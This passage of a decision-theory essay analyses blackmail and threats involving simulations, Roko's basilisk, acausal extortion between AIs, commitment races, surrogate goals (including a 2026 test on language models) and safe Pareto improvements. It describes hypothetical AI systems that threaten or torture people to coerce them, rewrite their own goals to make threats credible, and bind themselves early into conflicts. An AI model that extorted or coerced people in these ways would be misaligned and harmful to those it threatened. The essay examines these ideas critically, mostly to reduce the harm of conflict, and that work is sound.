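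Their most general method, which needs no simulations, measures how much the prediction would change if the agent's policy changed slightly. The more strongly a part of the world responds, the more credence the method gives her in being that part. They call this *generalised generalised thirding* and prove that it permits every ex ante optimal policy as long as the function has a well-defined slope. In a second version of the twins' story, the link between the sisters involves a square root, which no fixed number of simulated choices can reproduce. One way of applying the method gives Dorothea a credence of one sixth in being herself and five sixths in being at one of Theodora's two choices. Cooperating is then the better choice, as it is when judged in advance.

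It is hard to see how Dorothea could believe this, since she knows her own name and nobody has simulated her. The method also allows infinitely many sets of credences for the same problem, all permitting the same policies. Cooper and colleagues suggest that whether an agent identifies with something should depend only on how it behaves, so anything sure to act as Dorothea does might count as her. But the credences look more like a device for getting the right policy out of a causal calculation than an estimate of who she is. Adlam's suggestion that self-locating credences encode an agent's goals fits them fairly well.

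Even this method fails when the prediction can jump. Suppose a blackmailer reads a program's source code, works out its exact probability of paying, and sends a threat only if that probability is above one half. Raising the probability from 49.9 to 50.1 per cent then takes the chance of a threat from zero to one. No number of simulated choices can produce such a jump, because a tiny change in the probability makes only a tiny change in how the simulations are likely to choose. Cooper and colleagues prove that there is at least one problem with a jump in which causal decision theory rejects the only optimal policy under any reasonable view of self-location. By a reasonable view they mean, roughly, one that gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, treats the agent's act as influencing that copy's, and gives no credence to situations that can't arise. Their proof doesn't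 show that this happens in every problem with a jump.

The result also assumes that an agent who randomises does so afresh each time she chooses, and it can fail otherwise. A blackmailer who copies a program together with its random-number generator would break this assumption, because the copy's "random" choice would always match the original's.

### What a simulation should want

The argument assumes that the simulation wants the real woman to do well. Aaronson stipulated this when answering a reader who doubted that anything in a simulated world could be fixed in advance. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* concedes that the argument may fail at this assumption, and adds that anyone designing an agent would at least want to build in such a concern.

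If the simulation is selfish and expects the blackmailer to delete it whatever it does, the case becomes ordinary mechanical blackmail. A causal decision theorist who reads the letter has nothing at stake if she is the simulation, so she decides as though she were real. She pays, because paying saves the real woman $999,000. Her simulation reasoned the same way and paid, so the blackmailer sent the letter.

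A selfish evidential decision theorist who considers deletion worse than losing $1,000 may pay because paying is evidence that she will survive, even though it doesn't cause anyone to survive. If she refuses, she must be the simulation, and the blackmailer is about to delete her. If she pays, there is an even chance that she is real and will live.

Neal thinks it would be bizarre for a simulation not to care about the real person, because its thoughts are almost the same as that person's and it can never be sure that it isn't that person. He also doubts that such indifference is coherent. A simulation that cared only about "me", and not about people who closely resemble it, would be relying on a notion of "me" that changes from minute to minute. By the same standard, it should not care about its future self, and then it would have no reason to do anything selfish either.

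His point about uncertainty works for Newcomb's problem but not for a woman who refuses blackmail. She can work out that she is the simulation, because the real woman never gets a letter. If her only reason for caring about the real woman were that she might be her, she would lose the reason she needs to justify refusing. She would have to care because the two of them are similar.

The argument about future selves is also weaker than it looks, because tomorrow's self will remember today and carry on from it, whereas the real woman will never remember anything the simulation thought. Somebody could coherently care about her future selves but not about somebody who merely shares her past. Dr. Evil seems to have this attitude to Dup, and he surrenders because he is selfish. The simulation argument for refusing blackmail doesn't work on people who care only about themselves, even though a threat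 to torture a copy does.

An agent's designer can settle the matter by giving the agent a goal that refers to the real world, such as protecting a particular bank account. The agent would then want that account to be full whether or not it was simulated. Neal confines his conclusions to humans, but he notes that a program running on an ordinary computer could be copied perfectly, while a human brain probably couldn't. He is less sure whether a program and its perfect duplicate would be two conscious beings or one, and an agent would need an answer to that before it could divide its confidence between them.

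### Does doubt about identity rescue causal decision theory?

Critics of causal decision theory can accept the $499,500 calculation and still deny that it saves the theory. They think the right choice in Newcomb's problem shouldn't depend on whether a simulation cares about the real person, so if one-boxing is correct, it should be correct for selfish people too. Also, people who take one box are usually persuaded by the fact that one-boxers leave rich, and they can see this without wondering whether they are simulated.

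The critics' strongest example is an agent who plays against her exact psychological twin. If each twin wants money only for herself, causal decision theory still recommends defecting, however unsure she is about which twin she is, because defecting gets her $1,000 more whatever the other does. Both twins therefore defect and leave with $1,000 each instead of $1,000,000.

The doubt also doesn't always exist. Cooper and colleagues mention twins who wear differently coloured shoes. Each can look down and see which twin she is, though the colour doesn't affect how she reasons. This is one reason their method lets an agent give credence to being someone whose observations don't match hers.

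Most of these cases wouldn't trouble Neal, because he thinks defecting is right when two people merely come from the same population. If embezzlers from one population are paired at random, cooperators end up with $1,000 less on average than defectors. He suspects the feeling that they should cooperate is a moral one, which is ruled out because the players are stipulated to be selfish. His answer is fair for ordinary people, but it doesn't carry over to exact copies, because a cooperator paired with her copy never meets a defector and leaves with $1,000,000.

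The same gap remains for blackmail. If the blackmailer predicts his victims' choices from a questionnaire or from the behaviour of similar people, he doesn't simulate them, so a causal decision theorist who gets his letter can be sure that she is real. She then pays, however accurate his predictions are. A blackmailer who does use simulations would therefore want her to believe that he uses some other method.

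## Roko's basilisk: a threat that nobody sends

In Roko's basilisk, the threat is that a future AI might punish people for not having helped to create it. The AI doesn't exist yet and sends nothing, so people have to work out the threat for themselves. A blackmailer who simulates his victim, by contrast, still has to write to her if he wants her money.

### The post and its deletion

According to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong user called Roko posted the argument on 23 July 2010. It concerned Yudkowsky's idea of a superintelligent AI that would pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly the goals people would have after much moral progress. Such an AI would save lives from the day it was switched on, so it would want people to have paid for its creation as early as possible. Roko suggested that it might therefore have "precommitted to punish all potential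 donors" who knew about threats to humanity's survival but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. People who had never thought about the matter would be safe, because fear of punishment couldn't have influenced them. Reading the post could therefore expose someone to punishment, which is why the argument is named after the basilisk, a mythical reptile that kills with a glance.

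Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind, as *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out, though popular accounts often present his argument as an appeal for donations. When another user said that threats of torture would bring the institute now called MIRI a mob with pitchforks rather than more money, Roko replied that he sided with the mob. He also offered frightened donors a way to escape the threat. If every possible outcome happens in some branch of a quantum universe, anyone who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch, so a donor could buy a ticket, commit to donating the winnings, and count as having done her part.

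Yudkowsky deleted the post within four hours, after leaving an angry comment that is quoted in the LessWrong wiki's article, also called *Roko's basilisk*. In the comment, he called Roko an idiot and wrote that people could give a superintelligent blackmailer a motive to carry out its threats only by thinking about it in enough detail. He added that the right response was to ignore such blackmail, and that he doubted anyone knew enough to be in danger. After deleting the post, he banned the topic from the site for about five years.

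There is little evidence that LessWrong's users believed Roko, though many outsiders took the ban as proof that they did. By the site's own accounts, most commenters rejected the argument, and even RationalWiki, which is hostile to LessWrong, says that neither the site nor Yudkowsky endorses it. But the argument did frighten a few people badly. Roko mentioned somebody at the institute who had nightmares about it, and he later wished he had never come across the ideas, putting the chance of harm at something like 1 in 500. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, LessWrong moderator Raemon writes that a new user arrives with such fears about once a month. He finds that further explanation seldom reassures them, and suggests sleep, exercise, friends and perhaps a therapist.

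Yudkowsky later called removing the post "a huge mistake". He explained on Reddit that he had never thought Roko's version was right, but had feared that somebody might fix it, and that he saw no benefit in spreading an idea that could only hurt its readers. He had sounded less sure in his deletion notice, where he wrote only that he hoped the claims were false. That fits a worry about other versions of the argument.

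### What has to be true

The AI has a reason to punish someone for not donating, and she has a reason to donate, only if:

- she can model the AI well enough for her decision to depend on what it will really do;
- the AI still gains by punishing her once it exists;
- the punishment falls on her, on a copy she cares about or on a copy that she might be;
- she is someone who gives in to threats like this.

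### Why punish anyone afterwards?

By the time the AI exists, people have either donated or not, and torturing them can't get it built sooner. In a 2014 Reddit comment that the LessWrong wiki quotes at length, Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle. An AI that followed causal decision theory would not punish anyone. Neither would one that followed evidential decision theory, because it would already know when it was built and who had donated, so punishing people would give it no new evidence about either.

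An AI that followed functional decision theory might punish people who didn't help create it. The wiki explains why with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives before Bob but knows his source code exactly. The code makes Bob do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she hasn't, so she can read the threat before he exists. Alice is like Newcomb's predictor, and Bob is like the agent who sees a full box and still leaves the $1,000 behind. He punishes her even though it leaves him worse off, because he treats his policy as something she consulted before deciding whether to pay.

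Whether Alice should pay depends on which decision theory she follows. If she is a causal decision theorist and is convinced that Bob will exist and will punish her for not paying, she pays, because paying prevents the punishment, just as it stops the program in mechanical blackmail.

| Theory | Would an AI that follows it punish people? | Would a person who follows it and expects punishment pay? |
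|---|---|---|
| CDT | No | Yes, if the harm she expects to avoid is worth more than the payment |
| EDT | No, once it knows who paid | Yes, on the same condition |
| FDT | Only if its policy influenced enough people to pay | No, if refusing would usually have removed the threat; otherwise as for CDT |

The basilisk requires the AI, not its victims, to follow a decision theory like Yudkowsky's. A causal decision theorist who believed in the AI would be easier to extort than a functional one. The journalist David Auerbach was therefore nearly backwards about the victims when he wrote in *Slate* in 2014 that the basilisk threatens only people who accept such theories.

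### Telling a real threat from a bluff

Yudkowsky sees a further obstacle in the fact that the AI would do best if people donated out of fear and it then didn't punish the rest. The AI would have a reason to follow through only if a person could distinguish an AI that will punish her from one that just wants her to think so. He wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way even if they were trying to be. Raemon agrees and says he would want at least a planet-sized brain before trying to model such an AI.

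They may be asking for more accuracy than the argument needs. Suppose the AI values a donation at $1,000,000, and torturing a non-donor uses $1,000 worth of computing power. Suppose also that a policy of punishing non-donors raises the probability that a given person donates by *d*. If hardly anyone donates either way, the policy gains the AI *d* × $1,000,000 per person and costs it nearly $1,000, so it is worthwhile whenever *d* is above about 0.1 per cent. One-boxing in Newcomb's problem becomes worthwhile at the same margin, when the predictor is right only 50.05 per cent of the time. A person who was very slightly better than chance at guessing the AI's policy could therefore give it a motive to punish.

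So Yudkowsky has to show that the AI's real policy makes almost no difference to what people do, not just that they are bad at modelling superintelligences. It still seems likely that the policy makes so little difference. Someone who got the idea from a blog post would have read the same post whatever policy the AI later adopted. She might try to work out from general principles what a superintelligence would do, but people who try this reach opposite conclusions, and nobody can check who is right.

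Roko's AI would also have to count the torture itself as a harm, because it was meant to share human values. Roko thought it might accept that harm for the sake of the roughly 150,000 people who die every day it doesn't exist. If each death is as bad as losing $10 million, as in the example of Dave and the boxed AI, a minute's delay is as bad as losing about $1 billion, the same figure used there for a thousand years of torture. An AI that simply added up harms could then approve of the policy if the policy brought the AI's creation forward by more than a minute for every person it had to torture.

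Yudkowsky denied that an AI that tortures people could count as friendly. He said that if he had expected a design to torture people, he would have built a different one. This is a good answer for the AI that Roko described, since people who foresee its threat can decline to create it, as Roko wanted. It is less reassuring about an AI whose makers didn't choose its values carefully.

### Copies and the living

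In retellings such as *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), the AI tortures a clone. A person who doesn't care about copies of herself, and is sure that she isn't one, can ignore this threat. RationalWiki adds that an AI built long after her death couldn't make an accurate copy, because the information it needed would be gone.

Neither answer helps if the AI arrives while she is alive, since it could then punish her in person. Roko seems to have had this case in mind, since he imagined a future that would be pleasant for people who ignored the problem in 2010 and "a living hell" for many of those working on it. The objection about copies therefore refutes the popular version of the basilisk but not the original.

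### A demand that nobody can deliver

Every other threatener in these cases states a demand to the victim, but a future AI can't send a message into the past. It could put one into a simulation, but the real person would never receive it and so would be unaffected. The simulated person's experiences would no longer match the real person's, and anyone who got the message would know that she was simulated. She would then face an ordinary threat from an AI that already had her in its power.

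The real person has to infer the demand. Alice can infer Bob's demand because she has read his code, but the superintelligence doesn't exist, so nobody has read its code. The closest thing to a blackmail letter is Roko's post, which a person wrote, not an AI.

Once she starts guessing, she can think of many possible AIs. One might punish people who didn't help to create it, and a rival might punish people who did help the first. Another might punish everyone who gives in to extortion, in order to discourage it. Critics make the same objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. A different god might punish exactly that belief. *Explaining Roko’s Basilisk* calls the basilisk "a transhumanist Pascal's Wager", and the comparison is also the subject of a journal article, *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*

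Let *q* be the probability that some AI will punish a person for not donating, and *r* the probability that some AI will punish her for donating. If donating costs her $1,000,000 (*c*) and the punishment is as bad as losing $1 billion (*H*), a causal or evidential decision theorist should donate only if

*q* − *r* > *c* / *H*,

which here means a difference of more than 1 in 1,000. With *q* at Roko's 1 in 500 and *r* at zero, refusing has an expected loss of $2,000,000, so she should donate. If *r* is also 1 in 500, she should keep her money. The opposing threats don't have to cancel exactly, as long as the difference between them is small.

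Someone who takes the basilisk seriously can reply that the difference may not be small enough to justify refusing. If the punishment is a thousand times worse, a difference of one in a million is enough to make donating the better choice. There is also some reason to expect *q* to be larger than *r*, because people have to build the AI, and it seems more likely to approve of its builders than to resent them.

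That reply works only for someone who knows which AI is coming. A donor today has to choose between competing projects, and money for one may delay the AI that would have rewarded her. She also can't tell whether a particular donation would make any of the possible AIs more likely. So she has no good reason to think that *q* exceeds *r* by even one in a million, though she can't prove that it doesn't. If the imagined punishment can grow without limit, she faces the same problem as the victim of Pascal's mugging.

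### Threats between AIs that never meet

Most of these objections depend on how little people know about future AIs, but AIs might know much more about each other. LessWrong writers use *acausal trade* to mean a deal between agents that cannot communicate, in which each does something the other wants because it has worked out that the other will do the same. In *Acausal normalcy*, Andrew Critch gives the example of one civilisation making paperclips for another that values them, while the second gives some animals happy lives in return. The LessWrong wiki accepts that an agent that can bind itself to keep a costly promise could also bind itself to carry out a costly threat.

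*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* describes how this could happen between agents that do interact. Two agents watch simulations of their own game before they play, and in each simulation the simulated agents first watch simulations too. No agent can tell whether it is in the real game. The agents can sustain cooperation if each defects whenever it sees the other defect in a simulation, because defecting benefits an agent only in the real game and any given agent is probably simulated. But one agent can use the same strategy to extort the other. For instance, it might demand that the other cooperate while it defects whenever the number of simulations below them is a multiple of ten. The two agents share a game and a simulator, so this doesn't show that agents with no contact could do the same. Those agents would need some other way to learn about each other.

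Critch doubts that distant civilisations would use simulations at all, since they could reason about each other with proofs, which take much less computation. He cites Payor's lemma. Let *x* be the statement that both sides keep an agreement, and suppose that both will keep it if they can prove "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true". A six-line proof then shows that they will keep it, and neither has to simulate the other simulating it. One anxious reader of Raemon's post found this "a bit more scary", which is reasonable because a threatener could also use proofs to save computation. But a proof about an agent has to start from facts about how that agent decides, and people don't have those facts about any future superintelligence.

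Critch also thinks that deals between two civilisations matter less than norms that a great many of them could work out independently. He expects these norms to include respect for boundaries, such as not interfering with another civilisation without its consent. If he is right, an extortionist would be breaking a rule that most others supported. But he doesn't expect AIs to discover and obey such norms automatically. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai questioned whether norms would emerge at all, since civilisations might instead merge their goals into one. Dai also suggested that most participants could be AIs that other civilisations had created by accident, with unintended values, which would make their behaviour even harder to predict. Critch answered that merging goals is risky because a partner could exaggerate its preferences to get a larger share, so the parties would need rules about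 boundaries first.

The best remaining reason to take such threats seriously comes from the first comment under Raemon's post. The commenter agrees that extortion between humans and future AIs probably doesn't work, but worries about what happens once advanced AIs exist, because the argument from human ignorance will no longer apply. An AI acting for humanity could then be a target even if no human is. The commenter wants such AIs to be good enough at philosophy to correct their users' mistakes about these questions instead of just deferring to them. The LessWrong wiki recommends building agents that commit to refusing blackmail, but acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out formally what an equilibrium without blackmail would be.

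## A threatener committed to ignoring refusals

Committing to refuse blackmail, as the LessWrong wiki recommends, protects an agent only from threateners who respond to that commitment. Suppose a threatener has bound himself to threaten everyone in a town and to punish everyone who refuses, whatever he learns about them. He demands $10 from each person. The punishment is as bad for the victim as losing $1,000, and carrying it out costs the threatener $5. Unlike the predictor with the torture schedule, he waits to see who pays. The table compares him with a threatener who can foresee refusals and doesn't threaten people who would refuse.

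| | She would pay | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| He threatens everyone | She loses $10, he gains $10 | She loses $1,000, he loses $5 |
| He threatens only people who would pay | She loses $10, he gains $10 | Neither loses anything |

When a committed threatener meets a committed refuser, both get their worst result. The threatener's commitment looks pointless, since he does no better than the selective threatener in either column. It can benefit him only if his target learns of it and pays because of it. Her commitment to refuse likewise benefits her only if he learns of it before he decides whom to threaten.

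### When threatening everyone is profitable

Suppose he hasn't committed himself yet and can't tell payers from refusers, but knows what share of the town, *s*, would pay. His average profit per person is

$10 × *s* − $5 × (1 − *s*),

which is positive only if *s* is more than a third. For a town of 1,000 people:

| People who would pay | He collects | He spends on punishment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
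| 200 | $2,000 | $4,000 | −$2,000 |
| 333 | $3,330 | $3,335 | −$5 |
| 334 | $3,340 | $3,330 | $10 |
| 600 | $6,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |

So one person's refusal can protect a whole town. If 334 people would pay and one of them becomes a refuser, the threatener drops the scheme. The other 333 keep their $10, and the 666 people who would have refused anyway escape punishment.

But if 600 people would pay, 267 of them would have to become refusers to stop the threatener. Someone who becomes one alone reduces the threatener's profit by $15 and is punished. If she cares only about herself, becoming a refuser is worthwhile only if she is at least 99 per cent sure that it will stop him. If she cares about her neighbours as much as herself, and stopping him would save them as much as in the town with 334 payers, a chance of about 0.15 per cent is enough.

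A functional decision theorist also takes into account everyone whose choice depends on the same reasoning as hers. If 600 people reason as she does and the other 400 always refuse, her decision determines whether the threatener makes the threat, so she refuses. If only 100 reason as she does and the other 900 always pay, he still makes $8,500 when her group refuses, so she pays.

If a threatener can tell which individuals would pay, a refuser protects only herself, because he threatens the payers and leaves her out. If he has already committed to ignoring refusals, refusing doesn't protect even her. At most, it leaves him worse off for having made the commitment, which may discourage the next threatener.

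### The contest to commit first

Like the boxed AI, most threateners gain nothing by punishing someone who has already refused, so their threats are hard to believe unless they can commit themselves to carrying them out. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an AI could do this by visibly changing its goals so that it hated breaking its word. Potential victims can use the same method. In a story that opens the paper, an AI gives itself an enormous dislike of giving in to blackmail and makes sure blackmailers know.

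If both sides can commit in this way, each wants to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019) describes this contest in *The Commitment Races problem*. He uses "consequentialist" for an agent that considers only the consequences of its options, not how it came to have them. He calls such agents bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and cowards because they adapt to the incentives others set, including credible threats. Concern for reputation usually restrains them, but not if the stakes are high enough.

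The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, since the other driver now has to swerve or crash. If both throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash.

An agent counts as committing first, and wins the race, if the other side learns of its commitment while still free to adapt. The commitment can come later in time. Someone not yet born could win against a person living now, if the living person could predict the commitment accurately.

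Kokotajlo thinks updateless agents may be especially prone to such races. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, and an agent that does it early has had little time to think about which commitments are wise. The agents would all benefit if they all learned more before committing, but each benefits from committing before the others.

In his main example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then bind themselves to resist and punish bullying. One thinks bullying means demanding more than the *Nash bargaining solution*, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose they have $100 to divide, and the second AI has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the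 first AI about $67 and the second about $33. If each is committed to the solution that favours it, their demands add up to about $117, so each regards the other as the bully and they go to war.

An obvious objection is that AIs clever enough to bind themselves would see this coming. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early would make them do so before they were wise enough to choose well. He answers the objection that brutal threats are rare among people today by saying that an AI could bind itself far more easily than a person can, by altering its code, and could more easily prove that it had. His example is a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who luckily couldn't commit herself to it. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, and his argument shows only that they could happen.

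### Why look at an opponent's commitment?

A commitment can't influence someone who doesn't know about it. In the discussion of Armstrong's boxed AI, one commenter asked why anyone would bother to check an opponent's commitment when they would be better off if the opponent couldn't make one. Another answered that the AI may also have committed to carrying out its threat against anyone who refuses to check. But the person being threatened would have to learn about that second commitment too, and she has no more reason to look for it than she had to check the first.

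The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) bases a solution on this point. The post argues that an agent doesn't need to hurry, because it only has to commit before looking at the other side's commitment, and it can put off looking for as long as it likes.

Both sides may still choose incompatible demands, so the post proposes a way to limit the damage. Suppose two agents are dividing a pie, and each has committed itself, without looking, to taking 51 per cent. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, then destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each round of destruction leads to a smaller one, until both have 47 per cent.

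The extra destruction discourages agents from demanding too much. Without it, an agent could safely demand 70 per cent. It would get 70 if the other side asked for only 30, and otherwise it would still get the 49 it could have had by asking for less.

The method works well only if the demands add up to little more than the whole pie. Under the same rules, two agents who each demand *d* per cent get 200 − 3*d* per cent each. If both demand 55 per cent, they get 35 per cent each, and if both demand 60 per cent, they get 20 per cent each and destroy the other 60 per cent of the pie.

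Within days of posting this, the author found what might be a fatal flaw. Suppose some opponents behave like a rock with an ultimatum written on it, which nobody can negotiate with. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and give in to any opponent who turned into a rock without knowing about the exception. This would save it from some disasters and doesn't seem to encourage anyone to become a rock. But if agents reason this way, those who turn themselves into rocks without thinking about it will win.

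One reply to the post is that refusing a rock's ultimatum punishes whoever decided to become a rock. If most rocks were once greedy negotiators, people will learn to suspect all rocks and refuse them, so negotiators will no longer benefit from becoming rocks. Refusing deters greedy negotiators if they can foresee the refusals or learn from what happened to earlier rocks. It doesn't help the person who has to refuse a rock that nobody's policy influenced.

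### Why functional decision theory doesn't settle who yields

As with the town's predictor, a functional decision theorist should refuse a committed threatener only if a policy of refusing would have stopped him from making his commitment. When she can't tell whether it would have, she has to estimate *r*, the fraction of such threats that a policy of refusing would prevent. Her expected loss per threat is *c* if her policy is to pay and (1 − *r*) × *H* if it is to refuse. With *c* at $10 and *H* at $1,000, she should refuse only if *r* is above 99 per cent, so she should pay every time if more than 1 per cent of the threats would be made anyway.

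A threatener can also follow functional decision theory and consider what his target's refusal depends on. If she would refuse whatever he was like, threatening her costs him $5. But if she refuses only because she expects threateners like him to back down, he should be the kind of threatener who doesn't back down.

Two outcomes are then stable. Either he threatens and she pays, or he foresees her refusal and leaves her alone. In both, each is responding correctly to the other, and the theory doesn't determine which outcome they should reach. To choose between them, each would have to know how the other's policy would have differed if their own had, and functional decision theory has no general method for working that out. If both guess wrong, he threatens, she refuses, and both lose.

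The theory does better when the two sides are exact copies in identical positions. A player in Chicken who faces her twin can work out that they will both swerve or both crash, so she swerves. But a threatener and his victim want different things and choose between different acts, so neither can assume that the other will choose the same way.

### Threats, offers and hard bargaining

An agent who wants to refuse threats but accept offers, as Yudkowsky suggested when discussing the boxed AI, has to be able to tell them apart. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat as an announcement that someone will do something harmful unless they get what they want, when they would otherwise have no interest in doing it. In the paper's example, a rival says she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about a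 man's business unless he leaves the local market. Blackmail ordinarily means threatening to reveal something, but decision theorists often use the word for any threat meant to extract a concession.

Under this definition, the rival's reason for running the advertisements matters. If they would win her enough customers to be worth $100 anyway, her proposal to cancel them is an offer.

The definition also includes some ordinary haggling. Suppose a painting is worth $10 to its owner and $100 to a buyer, and the owner tells the buyer that she can pay $99 or go without. If she offers $50 and he walks away, he gives up a profit of $40, which he would do only to make her pay more. Yet most people would call this hard bargaining rather than a threat, because if she refuses to pay $99 she is no worse off than if they had never met.

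So one could also require that a threat leave its target worse off than if the two had had no dealings. The owner of the painting then isn't making a threat, while the rival and the blackmailer are. But suppose a lifeguard won't rescue a drowning swimmer until she promises him $1,000. She would have drowned without him too, so by this test he is making an offer. It seems like a threat because he owes her a rescue, and people can disagree about what they owe each other.

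Even with an agreed baseline, the target has to know why the other person arranged the harm, and that person can hide his motives or change them. The boxed AI, for example, might change its motives by making itself enjoy torture.

Deterrents count as threats too. The 2025 post on commitment races recommends promising to do any aggressor half as much harm as it has done. Nobody would want to do this harm for its own sake, and it leaves the aggressor worse off than if the two had never met. An agent that ignored every threat would therefore also ignore warnings not to threaten others.

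Functional decision theory doesn't need a definition of a threat, because it only compares policies. But that means it gives the buyer a reason to refuse hard bargains as well as threats. If the owner can foresee that she won't pay more than $60, he may ask for $60. He has the same kind of reason to adopt a policy of refusing less than $90. They again disagree about what division is fair, like the two AIs who ended up at war.

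### Surrogate goals

Since nobody knows how to prevent all such clashes, some researchers have looked for ways to make them less harmful. One proposal is to give an agent a *surrogate goal*, something it doesn't otherwise care about, for threateners to target instead. Caspar Oesterheld suggested this in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2016, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann named it a year later.

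In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice may get death threats from Bob. She changes her goals so that she also cares very strongly about keeping any platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across from existing. Bob can now demand money by threatening to make the sphere. If she refuses and he carries out this threat, he only makes a harmless platinum sphere.

Oesterheld and colleagues apply the idea to the man whose rival threatens him with advertisements. An AI agent negotiates for him, and he tells it to care as much about her burning $100 as about her spending $100 on the advertisements. Suppose that leaving the market would cost him $500, that the advertisements would cost him $1,000, and that the agent gives in to 60 per cent of threats. His expected loss from each threat is

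0.6 × $500 + 0.4 × $1,000 = $700.

If she threatens to burn money instead, and the agent still gives in 60 per cent of the time, his expected loss is only 0.6 × $500, or $300. She gains and spends as much as before. The surrogate goal removes the harm when extortion fails but, as Baumann acknowledges, doesn't stop her from extorting him.

Baumann gives several conditions for this to work. The surrogate goal mustn't distract the agent from its other goals, which is why Baumann chose something that hardly ever occurs naturally. The threatener also has to believe that the agent has the surrogate goal. And threats against it should be about as attractive to the threatener as threats against the original goal. If they are less attractive, he will keep threatening what the agent really cares about, or may punish the agent for changing its goals. If they are more attractive, he will threaten more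 often. In the town, the threatener needed a third of his victims to pay because each punishment cost him $5. If a surrogate goal reduced that cost to $2, he would need only a sixth to pay.

This balance is hard to achieve when the threatener has private information. If the rival can secretly get her $100 campaign for $80, she would rather threaten to run the advertisements than to burn $100. The man could tell his agent to fear the burning of $70 as much as the advertisements, but that would make him cheaper to threaten. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann thinks this trade-off is unavoidable in such cases.

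He also points out that the first two conditions conflict. People usually learn what an agent wants by watching what it does, and an agent that never does anything about platinum spheres gives no sign of caring about them. An AI whose goals others could inspect directly might avoid this problem.

Yudkowsky, who had a similar idea independently, objected that an agent with a surrogate goal wouldn't want to keep it. Once Alice really cares about platinum spheres, threats to make them are as bad for her as death threats used to be, so she has a reason to drop the goal or protect it with another surrogate. Baumann replied that she could bind herself not to change her goals again. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals at all. It could follow a policy of responding to threats about spheres as if it cared about them, because that policy protects what it does care about.

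Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could behave this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and measured whether a model was as likely to give in to one as to the other. Only explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked badly. Further training on examples worked best, and a three-step method worked nearly as well. In that method, the model detects a threat to burn money, translates it into the ordinary threat, and then responds to the translation in a fresh conversation, without knowing that the original threat was harmless.

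The tests also included 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats. In these, the three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the further training. The results show that a model can treat the two kinds of threat alike in simple cases where it can only give in or refuse. They don't show that a surrogate goal would deflect threats, because the tests didn't include a threatener who chose which threat to make.

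### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is a special case of a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how agents deal with each other that is guaranteed to leave nobody worse off, however they would otherwise have behaved. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country's parliament has appointed a commission to decide whether to demand the desert. By default, the commissions back their demands with soldiers, and if both demand the desert, the countries go to war.

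The parliaments could instead tell their commissions to raise no armies and to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. The table lists Aliceland's payoff first.

| Commissions' decisions | Countries' payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions are told to use | Countries' actual payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
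| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same decisions. Nothing changes for either country unless both make demands, and then both get 1 instead of −3. For example, if each commission makes its demand a quarter of the time, the countries avoid a war that would have happened one time in 16, and each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments can tell that the change can't hurt their countries even if they don't know how often the commissions make demands.

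This matters because the two sides may disagree about what would happen otherwise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, consider two drivers who could avoid a game of Chicken by choosing a winner at random. If each expects the other to swerve, neither will agree to the random choice. Both can accept a safe Pareto improvement while still expecting the other to swerve.

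The countries' plan works only if each parliament can see the other's instructions and make its own conditional on them. Otherwise Bobbesia could send an army against an unarmed neighbour. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes a similar arrangement for computer programs that can make their behaviour depend on each other. The programs work out what they would do by default and replace the outcome only if their demands would clash.

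The commissions must also treat the new game exactly like the old one, and they may not. A commission that knows a clash would be harmless may become bolder, and if only one side does so, the other gets the desert less often than before. Oesterheld and colleagues had the same worry about language models, so their three-step method hides the harmless version of the threat when the model responds.

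The main difficulty is that several safe Pareto improvements may be available, and the sides may prefer different ones. Suppose the countries could also agree that Aliceland will peacefully annex the desert whenever their demands clash. Bobbesia would still prefer this to war, but it would rather share the desert. Each country could then commit to accepting only the arrangement it likes best, which would start a new commitment race. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a country could accept whichever safe Pareto improvement the other side demands, as long as no further safe improvement is possible. It would still avoid war, but it might give up most of the benefit of doing so.

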